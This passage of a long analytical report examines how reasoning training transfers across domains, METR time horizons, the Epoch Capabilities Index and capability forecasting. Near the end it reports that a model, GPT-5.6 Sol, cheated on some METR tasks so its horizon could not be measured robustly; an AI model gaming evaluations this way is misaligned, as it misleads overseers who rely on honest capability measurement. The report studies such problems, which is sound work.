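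Existing models showed a similar split. Huan and colleagues evaluated more than 20 and reported the index for 15, including one they trained themselves. All nine that had learned by imitation had a negative index on tasks requiring little reasoning, compared with one of the six that had learned from rewards. On other reasoning tasks, 14 of the 15 had a positive index. The claim in the paper's abstract that most models fail to transfer their mathematical gains is therefore true only of tasks that need little reasoning.

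One example suggests that the imitating model goes wrong because it has learned to deliberate like its teacher even over easy requests. The team asked the models to write a resignation email to a boss, with a title in double angle brackets, and counted the words that the untrained model would have ranked differently. The model trained with rewards produced only 14 such words, while the imitating model produced 158, including "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively".

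Much of the drop in scores probably comes from the models failing to answer properly rather than losing knowledge. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the imitating versions of both Qwen and Gemma scored 0.0% on HaluEval. A model that had only forgotten how to spot fabrications would still get some answers right by guessing, and random guessing would score far above zero.

### New abilities or new habits?

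Cheng and colleagues have a theory that explains both gains and losses. They assume that a model first picks a strategy for a question and then carries it out. Its chance of success is the sum, over all strategies, of

chance of picking the strategy × chance of success with it

Suppose a hypothetical model works step by step half the time and answers at once the other half. On science questions, it succeeds 60% of the time when it works step by step and 30% when it answers at once, so it scores 45%. On a task that requires a short command in a fixed format, the figures are 10% and 50%, so it scores 30%. If mathematics training makes the model work step by step 90% of the time, without changing how well it carries out either strategy, its science score rises to 57% and its command score falls to 14%.

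There is some evidence for this. For each of 240 questions, the team compared 16 answers from the Qwen model before training with 16 from after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the untrained model used three strategies, while the trained model used the best-known of them, binary search, all 16 times. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these strategies may be new, but others would probably have appeared if the untrained model had made more attempts.

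Giving the models 1,024 attempts at each problem tests whether training lets them solve problems they couldn't solve before. On AIME 2024, training raised the Qwen model's single-attempt score from 16% to 33%, but the untrained model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 25. On BoxNet, a planning task outside the training data, training raised the share of problems solved at least once from 34% to 51%. So training on mathematics sometimes extends what a model can do in another domain, but often it makes a model more reliable at things it could already do.

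A better habit is as useful as a new ability to a user who asks once, but the distinction matters for the deep and contingent explanations. If training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, a gain in programming after mathematics training doesn't show that mathematics and programming are the same ability. The model may have learned to program from its original training text and needed only the habit of working carefully.

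### Training on conversation, puzzles and pictures

If a single ability underlies performance in every domain, training in other domains should also improve mathematics. Cheng and colleagues found a hint of this when they added 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's mathematics training. Compared with training on mathematics alone, the mixed training raised the model's CodeContests score from 23.6% to 30.2% and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, from 33.1% to 46.2%. Both runs lasted 200 steps, so the programming problems presumably replaced some of the mathematics training.

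Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, designed a more systematic test that separated the questions a model trains on from the way its responses are rewarded. They trained versions of the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on either 5,000 mathematics problems or 5,000 ordinary chat requests. The rewards came either from a program that checked the final answers to the mathematics problems or from a reward model that scored the whole response without knowing the right answer.

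| Benchmark | Before training | Mathematics, checked answers | Mathematics, reward model | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 79.4 |

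Chat training improved mathematics about as much as mathematics training did. Both raised programming by around 24 points, although neither was meant to teach it. Training on only 1,000 chat requests brought the HumanEval score to 83.5%. A model can't learn to program from 1,000 conversations, so training must have brought out an ability it already had. The reward model may also have scored sound reasoning higher, which would make chat training partly reasoning training.

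Transfer from mathematics to chat was weaker. Mathematics training with checked answers gave 45% of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 that chat training gave, and 71% of the gain on Arena-Hard. These gains are large given that the mathematics problems contain no conversation, but a competing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did no better on AlpacaEval 2.

The model trained on checked mathematics and the one trained on chat differ by three problems out of 500 on MATH500 but by 31 points on AlpacaEval 2. The single-factor model can't explain that gap, because it would give two models with almost the same MATH500 score almost the same score on every other benchmark. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger Qwen model. With a different AI judge the gap shrank to 13 points but remained well beyond chance.

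AlpacaEval 2 may measure popularity rather than capability, because an AI judge picks the better of two answers and chat training rewarded the model for answers that people were likely to prefer. The difference on Arena-Hard remained after adjusting for length and formatting, so longer answers with more bullet points don't fully explain it. Still, knowing what readers like may be a different ability from proving theorems.

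Several smaller experiments also bear on transfer, though most of them are weaker evidence than they first appear:

| Training | Result elsewhere | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Share of very hard mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36% | The model also imitated worked solutions to puzzles |
| Word association, based on the game Codenames | AIME 2024 rose from 43% to 57% in the smallest of three models and fell from 80% to 67% in the largest | Each change is about four problems out of 30 |
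| Technical questions, graded by an AI judge | GPQA Diamond rose from 24% to 32%, MATH from 50% to 53% | Guessing alone gives 25% on GPQA |
| Visual puzzles about graphs | MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, rose from 72.9% to 74.0% | The gain is small |

The logic puzzle result, from *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), is the best evidence here for a shared ability, because none of the training after the base model included mathematics. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) interprets the word-association results as a pattern that reverses with model size, but differences of four problems are too small to support that. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the source of the technical questions, reports a larger gain in science than in mathematics, which fits the training material.

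*GraphVerse* (2026), which describes the visual puzzles, highlights an increase in logical reasoning from 27.0% to 37.8%. Those percentages match 10 and 14 correct answers out of 37, so the increase is probably four questions. The modest overall gain fits the earlier finding that extra reasoning does little to correct visual errors.

### Facts and writing

Before reasoning training became common, researchers relied on prompting to make models reason. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, each testing whether models scored better when they wrote out a chain of thought before answering. Doing so raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

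Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed a similar pattern. On the MMLU exam, as much as 95% of the gain from written reasoning came from questions with an equals sign in the question or answer. Written reasoning seemed to help mainly with calculation. Anyone extrapolating from this in 2024 would have expected reasoning training to do little for history or trivia.

Thinking before answering also helps models recall facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested models on facts that take a single step to recall, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. Thinking first raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3 points. Leading models could recall 10% to 20% of facts only by thinking first.

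*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two reasons why reasoning helps models even when a question only requires them to recall a fact. Writing gives a model more computation before it answers, whatever it writes. Writing down related facts also makes the right one easier to retrieve, much as a person might remember someone's name after thinking about where they met.

These studies compare the same model with and without thinking, so they don't show what training on mathematics contributed. Ma and Hewitt looked for signs that such training had left recall underdeveloped. Asking four reasoning models to "think step-by-step" improved their trivia scores slightly but made three of them slightly worse at mathematics. Ma and Hewitt concluded that the models already reasoned as well as they could about mathematics but not about facts. The strongest model, GPT-5.2, doesn't fit that conclusion, because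 the request helped its mathematics at least as much as its recall.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with rewards for correct answers to trivia questions. On new questions from the same set, the share of its answers that contained the right fact rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its score on a set of real Google searches rose from 30.7% to 34.9%, and its score on the hardest set hardly moved (3.5% to 4.1%). So recall could still improve after the earlier reasoning training, and training on trivia improved it somewhat. The model also improved a little at mathematics.

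Writing appears to gain less. *R2-Write* (2026) compared Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that don't reason first. Reasoning helped on two creative writing benchmarks, but much less than on MATH500 or AIME. Good writing may depend on something other than reasoning, or these models may not have been rewarded enough for reasoning well about prose.

### A solver that fails the easiest puzzle

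Training can also leave gaps within a single task. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on a million written solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Each solution listed the 16 squares of a randomly scrambled board, followed by the moves a solving program had made.

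The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards. It can't have memorised them, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

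The cause is in the training data. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is 20 moves or fewer from the solution, so a million random boards have only about a 28% chance of including even one. Every solution passes through an almost solved board just before it ends, but the model saw those boards only as the result of a long series of moves, never written out at the start, so it learned to finish puzzles without learning to recognise one that was nearly finished.

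A person who can solve a hard puzzle can solve an easy one, so nobody would think to test whether a model that solves hard puzzles fails on easy ones. Testing the model on more random boards wouldn't reveal the gap. But Bhatia's model learned one game by imitation, without rewards for solving it. A large model that has read about many games and can be rewarded for the right result may not fail in the same way.

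Like the trouble with clocks, such a gap would count against a single dimension only if some models had it and others didn't.

### One ability or several?

Uneven gains from training allow two readings. Models may have separate abilities, or they may have one ability that some benchmarks barely draw on. In the single-factor model, such a benchmark has a small slope. The two readings agree about some results and disagree about others:

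| Result | One ability | Separate abilities | Observed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics training improves programming and science | Expected | Expected only if the tasks share skills | Usually |
| Other training improves mathematics | Expected | Expected only if the tasks share skills | Yes, with chat, code and puzzles |
| Some benchmarks gain little | Expected where the slope is small | Expected | Yes, in writing and vision |
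| Training lowers some scores | Not expected | Possible | Yes, though often because of answer format |
| Models equal in mathematics differ widely elsewhere | Not expected | Expected | Yes, in conversation |

Small gains in writing or vision therefore can't settle the matter. Training directly on the domain that gained little can help. If a benchmark's scores barely respond to capability, they should barely respond to any training. Chat training, however, raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 57 points while improving mathematics no more than mathematics training did. The scores had plenty of room to rise, and training on checkable answers achieved less than half of the possible gain.

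The evidence falls between Burnham's two worlds. Mathematics, programming and probably science overlap enough that training in one often improves the others. Conversation overlaps with them somewhat but also needs its own training. Instruction following can even get worse while mathematics improves. A developer who wants a model to be good at all of these has to work on more than one ability, though perhaps far fewer than there are benchmarks.

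These experiments used short training runs on models with at most 20 billion parameters, often starting from models that had never been trained to answer questions. Almost any training brings out a lot of hidden ability in such a model, so transfer may look stronger than it would in a finished product. But leading developers train much larger models on far more varied problems, which could produce broader skills than training on 48,000 mathematics problems.

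Burnham notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised training data, including practice tasks for particular industries. This is a further clue that mathematics training alone does not improve everything. But transfer could still be good, with specialised training adding further gains.

Burnham suggests testing finished models on unusual tasks that no developer has trained for. If the scores still followed general capability, that would favour the deep explanation. But people outside the companies don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract the most attention, which would make transfer look weaker than it is.

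## Do domains improve at different speeds?

Reasoning training works best where a program can check the answer, so one might expect AI models to improve faster at mathematics and programming than at writing or giving advice. Raw benchmark scores can't show whether they do, because two scores can rise at different rates even if only one underlying quantity has changed. The comparison needs a unit that means roughly the same thing in every domain, and the most popular candidate is the time a task takes a skilled person.

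### Measuring domains in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this unit in 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. An AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

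chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. METR's software tasks have an average slope of about 0.6, so the odds of failure rise by about 80% each time the task's length doubles. A model with a horizon of one hour would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 12 minutes.

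This is the single-factor formula with the extra assumption that a task's difficulty for AI depends on the logarithm of the time people need to do it.

The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the same tasks several times faster. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

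METR's own tasks are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined other domains, using nine existing benchmarks and scores that other people had collected. The human times were often rough. For a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, the researchers divided the exam's 180 minutes among its 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself solving some of the problems.

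METR estimated both the horizon and the slope when it had scores for single tasks, or for groups of easy and hard ones. Some benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both, so for those METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the score.

The assumed slope affects how fast a domain seems to improve. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people ten minutes, and the best AI score rises from 50% to 80%. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon has grown from 10 minutes to 50, or 2.3 doublings. If the slope is really 1.2, it has grown only to 22 minutes, or about 1.2 doublings. When METR tried the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with a much steeper slope than 0.6, this error made progress look too fast.

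These were the results in 2025:

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 0.6 doublings a year |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

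Time horizons aren't useful for video because longer videos are hardly more difficult for AI. A question about a long film may depend on only two or three moments. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a horizon of over 1,000 minutes, an absurd measure of ability.

METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. But benchmark designers may prefer subjects in which they expect AI to improve soon, and tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks it used mostly leave out.

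### A late start or a slower pace

A domain can be behind because it started later or because it improves more slowly. If it only started later, its horizon doubles as often as the leader's, so the gap in months stays the same. If it improves more slowly, the gap keeps widening.

Computer use seemed to have started improving later than software. In March 2025 its horizon was about 50 times shorter than software's, a gap of 5.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, software would have been at that level about 23 months earlier, in line with METR's own estimate of two years. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain some of the delay. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark of desktop tasks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to them. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where models can read a web page's structure as text, so inaccurate clicks can't be the whole explanation.

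The evidence that computer use improved at the same speed is weaker than the evidence that it was behind. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it had to assume the slope. If the true slope were 1.2, the horizon would have doubled about half as often as METR calculated.

Tesla's self-driving system is METR's one example of a much slower pace. Its time horizon doubles about every 20 months (0.6 doublings a year), compared with every four months for software. At these rates, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 500 in three years for software, but only 3.5 for self-driving. Tesla's system is a specialised product that has never been tested on mathematics or programming. Its slow progress therefore shows that driving is hard for AI systems built to do it, but not that the abilities of one general-purpose model improve at different speeds.

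Even within general-purpose models, different doubling times are compatible with a single capability dimension. Suppose doubling a task's length adds two ECI points of difficulty in mathematics but six in science. A model family that gains 12 points a year would double its horizon every two months in mathematics and every six months in science, the same range that METR found. The doubling times would differ because difficulty rises faster with task length in science, even though only one underlying capability had improved.

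If capability had only one dimension, the ratio between those two speeds should stay the same. For example, if the family started gaining 24 points a year, both horizons would double twice as often. A single dimension could not explain mathematics speeding up while science kept its old pace, unless the relation between task length and difficulty also changed.

### Where each domain stands now

Software horizons have grown from minutes to days:

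| AI model | Release | 50% time horizon in software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week |

The last figure comes from press coverage of METR's newest update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled about three times since Opus 4.5.

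The recent horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that when Opus 4.6 came out, METR's task suite had so few very long tasks that the 95% interval for the model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that the suite couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and has since added longer tasks. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

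Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If METR overestimated the length of every task by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long but would still double at the same rate. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

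On computer use, Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that the best OSWorld score rose from 12% to 66.3%, close to the 72% that people achieve. If all the tasks were equally long and the slope were 0.6, the horizon would have doubled about four and a half times in roughly two years, or once every five or six months. This fits METR's view that computer use started late but improves at a similar speed, although it relies on the same assumed slope. The latest result, GPT-6 Astra's 72.6%, is on the newer OSWorld 2.0, so it can't simply extend the trend.

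General-purpose models can now control robots too. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*). The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. One round of tests can't show how fast robot control is improving, or whether it is catching up with software or falling further behind. On ClockBench, by contrast, models closed most of their gap with people within a year.

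The most dramatic numbers come from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

A sixteenfold increase in the record rate doesn't mean that models improved sixteen times as fast. Many of these problems may be about equally hard for AI. If so, steadily improving models would solve almost none of them for years and then a large number within a few months. The rate would fall again once only much harder problems remained, even if models kept improving at the same pace.

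Models are clearly behind on work that requires judgment, but nobody has measured well how fast they are improving at it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes some open-ended tasks in METR's update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Without comparable results for earlier models, these tasks don't show whether progress on such work started later or is slower.

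The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that AI is improving more slowly at real work. He compares horizons on actual work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons analysts had extrapolated from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the recent pace real work would be about 18 months behind. Naam adds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one, which would make this a difference in speed as well as level.

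But four months is a short period, and the mix of work probably changed during it. Employees tend to give a better model harder and vaguer tasks, which would lower its measured success. METR's fixed tasks avoid that problem, but they are cleaner than most real work.

### The acceleration of 2024

The strongest evidence of a change in speed comes from the ECI. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. A similar analysis of METR's horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

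With so few records, the size of the speed-up is uncertain; its 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Reasoning models are the most obvious cause, and they remain a possible one even though the interval for the date of the change ends in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The method requires the two lines to meet, so if reasoning models brought a sudden jump in September, the best-fitting lines would have to steepen before it happened.

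A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for such a jump. It compared eight kinds of trend by how well each predicted results not used to fit it. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on these tasks and can't use outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on working under these limits. If progress sped up in mathematics but not on WeirdML, the ratio between their speeds changed, which couldn't happen if capability had a single dimension. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could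 easily have missed an acceleration.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. This is consistent with the training experiments, in which reasoning training on mathematics helped programming and science more reliably than it helped other domains.

Epoch AI scores mathematics and software separately, but it scales both sets of scores to rise at the same overall pace, so they can't show which domain is improving faster. The higher mathematics score that Lee reports for GPT-6 Astra therefore doesn't mean that mathematics has improved faster than software since 2023.

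A more recent acceleration at Anthropic also raises the question of whether all domains sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that METR found Anthropic's internal version of the ECI rose about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and a longer comparison period, starting in March 2024. A combined index can rise twice as fast because every domain sped up or because a few sped up a lot. Outsiders can't tell which happened because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

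### Does a point always mean the same amount of progress?

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued that none of these measures has equal intervals. On a thermometer, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. We need a scale with this property to say that AI improved faster in one period than in another. Lewis thinks that we can usually tell from our measures which of two models is better, but not by how much.

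Equal gains in a percentage score do not necessarily represent equal gains in capability. The last 5% of a benchmark may be much harder than the rest, or may consist mostly of questions with errors in the answer key.

The ECI turns scores into points on a continuous scale, which seems to avoid this problem, but the size of a point depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. On every benchmark, the formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Lewis concedes that swapping one reasonable curve for another would leave the broad trend much the same. The bigger problem, in this argument, is that all the benchmarks have to share one curve, because otherwise the fit could not distinguish faster progress from a change in the benchmarks.

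Time horizons are measured in minutes, but Lewis doubts that minutes are a unit of capability. In the figures Lewis uses, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If every minute counted equally, the 426-minute gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be more progress than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings avoids this absurd result, but then we have to assume that every doubling is an equal step.

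The assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time also seems to be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without it. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

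Lewis uses the argument to question the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around that time, mostly in mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning. They separate models more sharply than older benchmarks, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average by Lewis's calculation. METR's suite combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, which may also separate models more sharply. Both measures could therefore bend upwards because researchers began testing reasoning models on reasoning tasks. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, shows no bend, which is consistent with Lewis's argument.

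For METR's horizons, Fithian's result suggests the opposite. The longest horizon reached 30 minutes in October 2024, the month in which Epoch AI placed the acceleration. Each doubling required less improvement in the models before that point than after it, so growth should have slowed. It sped up instead, so correcting for the unequal steps would make the acceleration larger.

Lewis's explanation is more convincing for the ECI, where the mix of benchmarks changed at about the same time as the models. Its practical warning is nearly the same as Epoch AI's. We can infer little about other kinds of work from the acceleration, whether reasoning models got better mainly at checkable tasks or researchers mainly added checkable tasks.

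### Comparing speeds by date

Which domain improves faster can depend on whether we measure growth in minutes or in doublings, and we can't tell from the data which measure is right. Suppose that in one year the horizon in mathematics grows from 10 minutes to 80, and in computer use from half a minute to 8 minutes. Mathematics gains more minutes (70 compared with 7.5), but computer use doubles more times (four compared with three).

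Dates don't have this problem. Mathematics reached 8 minutes before computer use did, whether we count minutes, doublings or anything else that rises with the horizon. The number of months between the two dates is also the same on every scale. Claims about relative speed survive Lewis's argument to the extent that they rest on dates:

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| AI solved famous open problems before it could count mugs reliably | Yes |
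| In March 2025 computer use was about two years behind software | Yes, if tasks of equal length are a fair match |
| The software horizon doubles about every four months | Yes, as a statement about human time but not about capability |
| OSWorld and ClockBench each gained about 54 points, so models improved equally at both | No |
| AI capability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 | No, only the index did |

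The two-year lag can be checked without counting doublings. In March 2025, the software horizon was about 100 minutes and the computer-use horizon was 50 times shorter, or about two minutes. GPT-4 already had a software horizon of five minutes when it came out in March 2023, so software passed two minutes at least 24 months before computer use reached it.

The remaining weakness is the choice of which levels to match. Two minutes of clicking through menus may not be comparable to two minutes of programming, and matching the domains by how close AI came to human experts could give a different lag. But readers can at least examine this choice, whereas few would think to question the curve that determines the size of an ECI point.

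A change in the lag between two domains can also show that they are improving at different speeds. If computer use reached two-minute tasks 24 months after software did, but reached 30-minute tasks only 12 months after, it would be catching up. If the lag at 30 minutes were 36 months, it would be falling behind. Testing this requires computer tasks of many lengths and results from several generations of models, which METR didn't have for OSWorld in 2025.

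Progress in self-driving is harder to compare with progress in software because there is no obvious way to equate a safe drive with a finished program. At the rates METR found, Tesla's system takes about five and a half years to improve tenfold on its own measure, while software models take 13 months to reach a tenfold longer horizon. These rates show that driving falls further behind each year only if the two tenfold improvements are comparable.

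The lag between software and judgment can't even be measured yet, because no model has designed an evaluation that METR's staff found useful.

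## What can a single number forecast, and where does unevenness defeat it?

People use capability scores to forecast how a model will score on another benchmark of a familiar kind, how it will do at an untested kind of task, and when AI could take over a whole job or automate AI research. A single number works fairly well for familiar benchmarks but badly for whole jobs, because a job can depend on the one skill that a model lacks.

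### Scores on familiar benchmarks

The single-factor formula can predict a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't taken, as long as a few other models have taken it. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 scores 30% on a new programming benchmark and a model with an ECI of 160 scores 60%. Only one curve of the ECI's type passes through both results, and it has a slope of 0.125 and a difficulty of 156.8. It predicts that Claude Fable 5.2, with an ECI of 174, will score about 90%. If the second model had scored 55% because of bad luck, the prediction would be 84%.

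Real predictions have larger errors because models have lasting strengths and weaknesses. By the rough estimate from Epoch AI's correlations, the general factor leaves about 32% of the variation in scores on a typical benchmark unexplained. If those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical prediction error is about 11 points. Also knowing how good the model is in the benchmark's domain would cut the error to about 9 points.

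The forecast will also be too high for a model whose developer trained it to do well on existing benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. Those models would probably score below the forecast based on their ECI on a benchmark too new for anyone to have trained for.

The index itself has been fairly predictable. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI extended the trend in record scores among reasoning models and projected a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174. The actual record that month was 174, at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the trend. One such result isn't enough to show that the trend has changed, though we would expect it if progress had sped up again.

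### From index points to hours of work

It is hard to tell from an ECI of 174 how much work a model can do, so analysts convert ECI scores into METR's time horizons. When the index launched in 2025, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the 50% horizon. Epoch AI still gives that figure, but describes it as the relationship at launch.

Later results let us check this. The table combines Epoch AI's current scores with METR's horizons. The last five horizons come from METR's data file, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

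| AI model | ECI | 50% time horizon in software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 19 minutes |
| o3 | 147 | 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 153 | 5.9 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155 | 6.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 12.0 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 156 | 5.7 hours |

A straight line fitted to these nine models gives 4.9 ECI points per doubling of the horizon. The growth rates also imply about five points per doubling, since the record ECI rises by 14 points a year and METR's horizon doubles every 129 days, or 2.8 times a year. For GPT-6 Astra, which isn't in the table, the line predicts a horizon of about 50 hours. METR measured about a work week, according to press reports, so the old rule still holds.

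The relationship holds across generations of models but not among models of the same generation. The ECI accounts for 94% of the variation in the nine horizons (on the doubling scale), but only about a fifth of it among the last five. GPT-5.4 has a slightly higher ECI than Opus 4.6 but less than half its horizon. METR's intervals for the two models overlap, so the reversal may be measurement error, but either way the ECI did not help rank them.

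Forecasts made in advance have been off by a factor of nearly two. In late 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI to predict time horizons that METR hadn't yet published. According to the website Aigazine, Epoch predicted about 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured 5.9 and 4.9 hours.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, did the same with Anthropic's own version of the index. The fit explained over 99% of the variation among past models. It predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours. METR later measured 3.1 hours for an early version, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.7. Such a close fit still allows errors of this size because the horizons range from minutes to many hours. A fit can easily capture that range and still be off by a factor of two for a single model, which is about four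 months of progress.

Sometimes there is no reliable horizon to predict. Metavert describes METR's attempt to test GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust. The highest is more than four doublings above the lowest, or about 22 ECI points.

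The conversion also applies only to tasks like METR's, as Naam's comparison with actual work inside OpenAI and Google suggests. Anyone who reads "50 hours" as a week of an employee's ordinary work is making a different forecast, supported by much less evidence.

### Describing an unfamiliar task by its demands

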